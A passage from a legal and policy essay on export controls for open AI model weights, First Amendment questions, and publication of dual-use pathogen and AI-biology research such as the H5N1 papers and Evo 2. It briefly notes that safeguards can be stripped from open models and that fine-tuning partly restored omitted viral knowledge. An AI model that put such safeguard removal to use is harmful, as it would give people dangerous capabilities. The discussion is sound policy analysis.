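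Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above some technical threshold in ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that do not yet have their own entry. This would cover weights that a company keeps private. However, if BIS refused a company a license to sell its weights to a customer in Brazil, the company could still lawfully post them publicly unless section 734.7 were also amended.

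Suppose a startup receives an "is-informed" letter from BIS the day before it plans to upload a model. The weights are still unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR, and BIS can require a license before the startup sends them to a foreign partner. It is less clear that BIS can stop the upload. The startup could rely on BIS's guidance that a first posting needs no license, but BIS could withdraw that guidance, and few founders would risk a criminal case to test the question.

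Letters also depend on BIS learning about a release in time, and they bind only the company they name. In June, Anthropic could comply by turning off its servers, but a developer that had posted its weights the day before could not have complied that way.

Congress could go further than BIS by passing a statute that requires a license to release weights to anyone, including Americans. Export controls do little about misuse within the United States. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, described an option that would require an agency to approve releases in advance. It gave the example of models trained on biological data, where restricting access might make it harder to acquire biological weapons.

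The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that Mayer Brown discusses, is much narrower. It would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and the firm reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power in June. The bill would not affect published weights.

None of these routes would have stopped Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, from posting the weights of its Kimi K3 model on July 27, 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures place the model within one generation of the American frontier. BIS could claim authority over foreign weights trained on American chips, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it would struggle to enforce that claim in Beijing. It could more easily act against a copy on an American server, though users could then download the model elsewhere.

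In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List. Listing a company restricts what others may send to it, not what Americans may download from it. It might slow development of the company's next model, but it would not remove models already released. The Chinese government may have more influence over the supply, and Uren reported that it was considering its own export restrictions, including on open-weight models.

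### Sanctions law and the Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) also lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. These sanctions powers are in some ways broader than BIS's. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, for example, already cover some cloud services.

But in 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings. In 1994 Congress clarified that the amendment covers these materials in any format. Federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

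Whether model weights are informational materials is unsettled. A developer could compare them to a recording, since they are a finished file that anyone can copy. The government could answer that people use a model to perform tasks, rather than for the content of the file as they do with a recording. The Treasury's version of the exemption covers only materials that already exist, so the argument is stronger for posted weights than for answers that a hosted model writes on request. Legion nevertheless raised the argument for Fable, a hosted model.

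The amendment limits IEEPA but not the Export Control Reform Act. It might therefore protect a developer against a Treasury order. If the government used emergency powers to ban imports of Chinese weights, the amendment might also protect an American who wanted to download them. It would not help against an amended section 734.7. Legion had a similar difficulty, because neither of the legal bases Lutnick cited was IEEPA.

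### Are weights speech?

Courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* treated source code as speech partly because programmers read it, but people don't read a model's billions of weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On this view, the government could license weights if it had any reasonable justification, but would have much more trouble suppressing a paper on how to train them.

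Others begin with what a model produces. An essay in Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must show a compelling interest that no less restrictive rule would serve. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, instead bases protection on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as what to train a model on and what it should refuse to do. Both rights concern a model's answers more directly than its weights. If the same model is available as a hosted service, a ban on downloading it does not stop anyone from reading its answers.

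Salib takes a middle position. He argues that an AI system's output is not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that its user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. But Salib also argues that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak and listen, such as loudspeakers, and he accepts that laws on weights could sometimes be unconstitutional. This approach would most naturally lead to intermediate scrutiny, the test that the Sixth Circuit discussed in *Junger*.

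The middle position seems the most convincing. Weights are a working part of a machine, but that machine mainly produces text, so the comparison with gun files is weaker than it first appears. If BIS restricted a model because it can break into computers by itself, it would be regulating a function. A court should be more suspicious if BIS restricted a model because it explains how to grow a pathogen, since that would be restricting information. Under the Third Circuit's test for gun files, it would also matter who was sharing the weights and why. A university group that posts a model for others to study has a stronger claim than a company distributing a product.

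Under intermediate scrutiny, much would depend on whether comparable models were already public. The government might be able to show that restricting a model far ahead of any public one would reduce a real harm. It would struggle to show this for a model no better than Kimi K3, because foreigners already have an equivalent.

Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is good advice, since a government that leaves them out risks losing the whole system in its first serious lawsuit. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* lists what courts look for when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a judge, and a government that bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

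Is-informed letters do badly on these tests. BIS sends them privately and without a hearing, and the Export Control Reform Act shields most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. A safer system might let a developer release a model 30 days after submitting its test results unless the government persuaded a judge to block the release. That process would be slower and more public than the June letter, and officials might not welcome that in an emergency.

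### Should the government try?

Khawam advises aiming export controls at chokepoints. This fits current law, which gives the government considerable control over chips and unreleased weights but almost none over a file that is already public.

Defenders of open release doubt that restricting access to a model keeps others from getting its capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to a small group of organizations. Within weeks, according to R Street's *Model Panic*, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results by running several older open-weight models in parallel. This is a useful warning, but the firms were searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching without knowing where to look. R Street would rely on voluntary federal guidelines and better tools for checking models.

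The defenders also expect restrictions to help China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model the day after the June directive and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai almost certainly built the model before the directive, which therefore probably changed the advertising more than the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models, but the change is still very large. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home.

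American companies mostly oppose a ban. Microsoft's August 2026 open letter compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia came out against blanket bans in July, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that a ban on open weights would not address the conduct the government complained about, which involved smuggled chips and fraudulent access to American models.

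A third group wants the government to review models before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models is "a terrible idea", but argues that they should face the same safety requirements as closed ones and that the government should ban any that fail. One strong argument for this is that a company can repair a hosted model or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, whereas a review of an open model is useful mainly before anyone has downloaded it. But a review that can block a release is a licensing system, with all the constitutional problems that involves.

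By contrast, the White House has exempted open-weight models from the voluntary review of models' cyber capabilities that it ordered on June 2, 2026. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the exemption covers models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. Tech Brew suggests that one reason for the exemption is that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so reviewing them achieves little. That argument supports not testing the safeguards, but it is a poor reason not to test what the model can do without them, since some users will run that version.

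## What do the exclusions mean for research on dangerous pathogens, chemicals and nuclear technology?

American export law restricts how scientists share dangerous know-how privately, but mostly leaves them free to publish it. Technology for producing a listed pathogen or chemical is subject to the EAR unless it has been published or comes from fundamental research. A microbiologist at a company may therefore need a license to email a colleague in Brazil a method that a journal could lawfully print.

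The pathogen lists are an imperfect guide to danger because they mostly name particular species and strains. In *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, Millett and Rutten (2020) found that this approach made it needlessly unclear how the controls applied to the new coronavirus. They discussed basing the lists on genetic sequences, diseases or biological functions instead.

The rules for a chemical depend largely on whether it is a weapon or an ingredient for making one. The Commerce Control List covers many of these ingredients, known as precursors, while nerve agents such as sarin are on the US Munitions List. Unpublished know-how for making a nerve agent therefore falls under the ITAR, whose exclusions are narrower than the EAR's.

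### Two bird flu papers

The best-known dispute about publishing dangerous research concerned H5N1 bird flu. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread between humans. The true death rate was probably lower, because official figures left out undiagnosed mild cases.

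In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made H5N1 strains that could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The scientists wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve to cause a pandemic, and which mutations health officials should watch for.

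Fouchier's team prepared a paper for *Science* and Kawaoka's submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and only secondarily about laboratory accidents. The board had no legal power to stop publication.

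The board wanted the missing details to be available to scientists with a proven need for them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that nobody had both the authority and the willingness to choose the recipients, partly because one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was international. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that redaction was unworkable and called for full publication.

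In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, subject to some clarifications. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, infers that the revisions mostly changed some terminology and explained the benefits of the work more fully.

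*A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* argues that NSDD-189, the Reagan directive on research, left the government to choose between open publication and classification, unless it invoked export controls. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Export controls were a weaker alternative than the paper suggests, because the EAR do not stop authors from publishing.

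Export controls could, however, have obstructed the plan to share the missing details selectively. BIS now advises that a detail scientists withhold from a paper for security reasons becomes subject to the EAR. On that reading, Kawaoka's university could have published the full method without a license but would probably have needed one to send it to any foreign laboratory, because BIS did not drop the requirement for Australia Group countries until 2023.

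### A Dutch export license for a manuscript

According to a March 2012 letter in the records of the lower house of the Dutch parliament, sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export license. *Science* is an American journal, so the Dutch government treated submitting Fouchier's manuscript to it as an export.

CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier as saying the team would "never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript". According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), breaking the law could have brought up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied for the permit under protest on April 24 and received it three days later.

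*Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Bleker, 2012), the minister's short letter to parliament, cites only the American board's favorable advice and the US government's acceptance of that advice as reasons for granting the export license. A ministry statement also mentioned the freedom to publish, health and safety. The Dutch government, which had the legal power to block the paper, thus relied heavily on a foreign board that had no such power. *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

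Enemark describes this as the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export license to submit a manuscript to an international journal. Fouchier and Erasmus did not want the requirement to become a precedent, so they challenged it in court even though they had the license.

### The Haarlem ruling and the appeal

The EU's 2009 export regulation covered technology for highly pathogenic bird flu, but it had exceptions for "basic scientific research" and information "in the public domain". It defined basic research as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Information was in the public domain if someone had made it available without restrictions on sharing it further. The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exceptions.

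Fouchier argued that the project was basic research into how flu viruses become able to spread through the air, and that the methods were already in the literature. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical goals, even if the overall purpose was fundamental. It also argued that the known methods had produced new results, and cited *Science*'s interest in the results as evidence.

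In September 2013, the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It held that judges should read the exceptions narrowly because the regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court found that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. The court accepted that licensing could delay research, but gave more weight to controlling proliferation.

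The court's reasoning about the public domain was sound, because new results cannot already be public. Its reading of basic research is less convincing. Almost every experiment has a practical goal, such as growing a cell or changing a gene, but the definition is based on the *primary* purpose of the research. If a practical step were enough to disqualify a project, little laboratory work would count as basic research.

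Fouchier appealed, and in June 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the exceptions applied. It reasoned that the district court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had received the license and suffered no damage that a court could remedy. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government believed the litigation had vindicated its approach. The annulment weakens that claim, because it removed the only judgment in the government's favor.

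An American author with the same manuscript would not have needed an EAR license.

| | EU rules, as the Haarlem court read them | EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research outside the controls | Basic research without a practical goal | Basic and applied research that scientists are free to publish |
| New results in a manuscript | Controlled until they become public | Published once the author submits them for publication |
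| Sending a paper on a listed virus to a foreign journal | Needs a license if the journal is outside the EU | Needs no license |

The Dutch approach would create a lot of work if officials applied it consistently. Charatsis cites an estimate by the European Society for Virology that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information about listed pathogens. The approach could also miss dangerous work. Fouchier told CIDRAP that the ruling would not affect the team's planned experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus then killing people in China, because H7N9 was not on the EU list.

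### Conditions on federal research money

Funding agencies have much more control over research on dangerous pathogens than export officials do. Since 2012, they have required extra review of some "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A 2024 policy combined and expanded these reviews.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the government to replace that policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. Under an NIH notice from that June, quoted by the University of Maine, the agency would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspend it elsewhere.

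The replacement came 14 months later, when the United States Government (2026) issued its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20. The policy prohibits federal funding for experiments that are likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes and could have serious consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection, and recreating an extinct virus. An experiment that only might produce one of them can receive funding if an independent board finds that the ban does not apply to it.

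Fouchier's experiment would probably fall under the ban today because its purpose was to make a dangerous virus more transmissible. The policy also bars funding for life-science research in countries of concern and for research by listed institutions or individuals outside the United States. Researchers who break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

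Little of the policy concerns publication. If a journal asks authors to identify risky work, they must describe their precautions and how their institution reviewed the research. The government suggests that journals review such papers more strictly but does not require it. Universities must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security", a phrase the policy does not define. A cautious university could read this as a duty to withhold results.

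The United States Government left the export regulations unchanged, but the funding policy can affect whether research qualifies for the exclusions in those regulations. An approved project needs a plan for reducing its risks, which may cover technology transfers and how researchers share information. Researchers remain free to publish if the plan only requires them to tell a journal about the risks, but if it forbids them to show drafts to foreigners, the results do not qualify as fundamental research until the researchers have met that condition.

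Much of this is not yet in operation. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still described NIH's requirements as pending and previously identified projects as paused.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the prohibited research so broadly that it could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Under the policy, companies that take no federal money can still do the experiments, and the government says it needs new legislation to stop all such work.

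### Nuclear know-how and help to weapons programs

The Energy Department has its own rule for nuclear technology, Part 810 of its regulations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the EAR do not cover technology for producing special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, when that technology is under the Energy Department's exclusive control. Part 810 also applies to American help for foreign nuclear power programs, including information given to foreign nationals inside the United States. A general authorization covers many transfers to friendly countries, and other transfers need specific approval from the Secretary of Energy.

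Since a 2015 revision, Part 810 has excluded publicly available information and technology and the results of fundamental research. Technology can qualify once its author has prepared it for publication, so a nuclear engineer can probably send a manuscript to a foreign editor without approval. A reactor company in Tennessee may need approval to explain an unpublished fuel design to a visiting Indian engineer, but not to discuss one that is already in a journal. The exclusions don't cover Restricted Data, the category of nuclear secrets that stays controlled even after publication.

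Americans can violate section 744.6 of the EAR even when they share only public information, because the section covers what people do as well as what they send. It bars Americans anywhere in the world from knowingly supporting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs without a license. A virologist who helps a foreign army choose among published methods for a weapon could violate this rule even if all the advice came from journals. Publishing a paper that such an army might read is different, because the author is not knowingly supporting its program.

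### Biology models and the data behind them

Developers train some AI models on DNA or protein sequences, much as they train language models on text. Scientists use these biology models to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules. If a developer posts a biology model's weights for anyone to download and share, the weights count as published under the EAR, just as a general-purpose open model's weights do.

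Developers can choose to limit such a model, as they did with Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released openly in February 2025. They trained it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, although export law did not require this.

In their own tests, the developers found that Evo 2 performed poorly on the omitted viruses, as they had intended. In a 2025 paper, James Black and colleagues tested whether others could undo the omission by training the model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. They reported that the model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also identify some coronavirus mutations that help the virus evade immunity, but only slightly better than chance.

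The omission was therefore an obstacle, but a weak one, because anyone can download viral genomes from public databases. The test measured prediction, so it does not show that the altered model could design a working virus, and it provides little evidence about newer models. The effect of leaving out data may last longer in language models. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without texts about biological threats resisted extensive later training on such texts. It could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a question.

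The July 2026 policy allows purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make a risky design in the laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

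Some scientists want to restrict the most hazardous data before it reaches an AI model. In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed "biosecurity data levels". These would keep most biological data open and place tighter controls on a small share, such as new measurements linking a virus's genetic sequence to how easily it spreads.

Restricting access to research data would bring some of it back under export control. Suppose a university measures how hundreds of mutations affect a listed virus, then decides to give the results only to approved users. Because the university has chosen to restrict the dataset, it counts as neither published information nor fundamental research. If it contains the controlled know-how for producing the virus, sending it to an approved laboratory in Brazil requires a license. The university could avoid the license requirement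 by publishing the full dataset, but that would defeat the purpose of restricting access.

Banning the posting of such data would require amending the EAR's definition of "published", as was done for gun files, or passing a new statute. A ban would make the most sense for data that nobody has released yet.

### Publishing tests of dangerous abilities

AI developers and outside researchers test whether models could help someone make a weapon, and they often publish the results. A score or a general description of the test rarely contains controlled technology, and publishing it takes it outside the EAR in any case. The test questions, the experts' reference answers and the AI's most useful replies are more sensitive.

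WMDP, released in 2024, is a public set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Researchers removed sensitive items before its release and checked it against the EAR and the ITAR. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, kept most of its questions private so that they would remain useful for testing and not spread.

In an earlier example involving chemicals, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported in 2022 that software built to find medicines had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They published the warning but not the list of molecules. The published article can circulate freely, but the company would have to check the ITAR and the EAR before sending the unpublished files to a foreign laboratory.

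The same applies to an AI company that wants foreign experts to check its unpublished biological tests. If the answers include controlled know-how for a listed virus, the company would need a license to send them to a specialist in Brazil, but generally not to one in Britain, which belongs to the Australia Group. If a test covers nuclear technology, the company must also consider Part 810 and the rules on Restricted Data. Export controls therefore make it harder to have a dangerous test checked privately than to publish it, which discourages private checking, the more careful choice.

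### Should authors decide, or the law?

People who want authors, editors and funders to decide what gets published can cite the H5N1 case. The American board had no legal power, but it got the authors to revise their papers. The Dutch license added a three-day wait and a three-year lawsuit, and apparently changed nothing in the paper. Officials also have little evidence for judging such cases. Enemark argues that the Dutch government could not measure the chance of a pandemic or an attack, or compare the possible benefits and harms on a common scale.

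A published method is also less useful to a terrorist than it may appear, because laboratory work depends on skills that a paper does not convey. Withholding it harms public health, since countries that supply virus samples expect to share in the research. Enemark adds that a government that hid such methods could be accused of developing weapons in secret.

Scientists and journals benefit from publishing, while the whole world bears the risk. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* found that editors almost always chose full publication for papers of this kind. A paper that gathers scattered facts into one clear account can save a reader a great deal of work, even if similar methods were already public, as Fouchier argued. Publication may also lead less careful laboratories to repeat the experiment. Enemark cites an estimate that the chance of an accidental infection approaches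 20% over ten years.

Enemark proposes a compromise, a "permit for targeted export" that would let authors send the full paper to a list of approved scientists. The government would also give the findings to every country in the Biological Weapons Convention. The American board's first plan failed because nobody could choose the recipients, and Enemark's proposal would solve that problem. But more than 180 countries belong to the convention, so the findings might not stay secret for long. Authors would also lose much of the credit that makes publication worthwhile.

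Legal limits on laboratory research are better applied before the experiment than at publication. By the time Fouchier had a manuscript, the virus existed and the team had announced the result at a conference. An American licensing rule for papers would also be a prior restraint. A law requiring safety review of the riskiest experiments, whoever paid for them, would close the gap in oversight of private companies without having officials decide what scientists can publish.

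That approach works less well for AI. Training a biology model doesn't involve handling a dangerous virus, and much of the risk begins when someone releases the weights or the data. A legal limit on publication is therefore easier to justify for an exceptionally dangerous model or dataset than for a scientific paper, but the government would first need a reliable way to identify which models and datasets are that dangerous.
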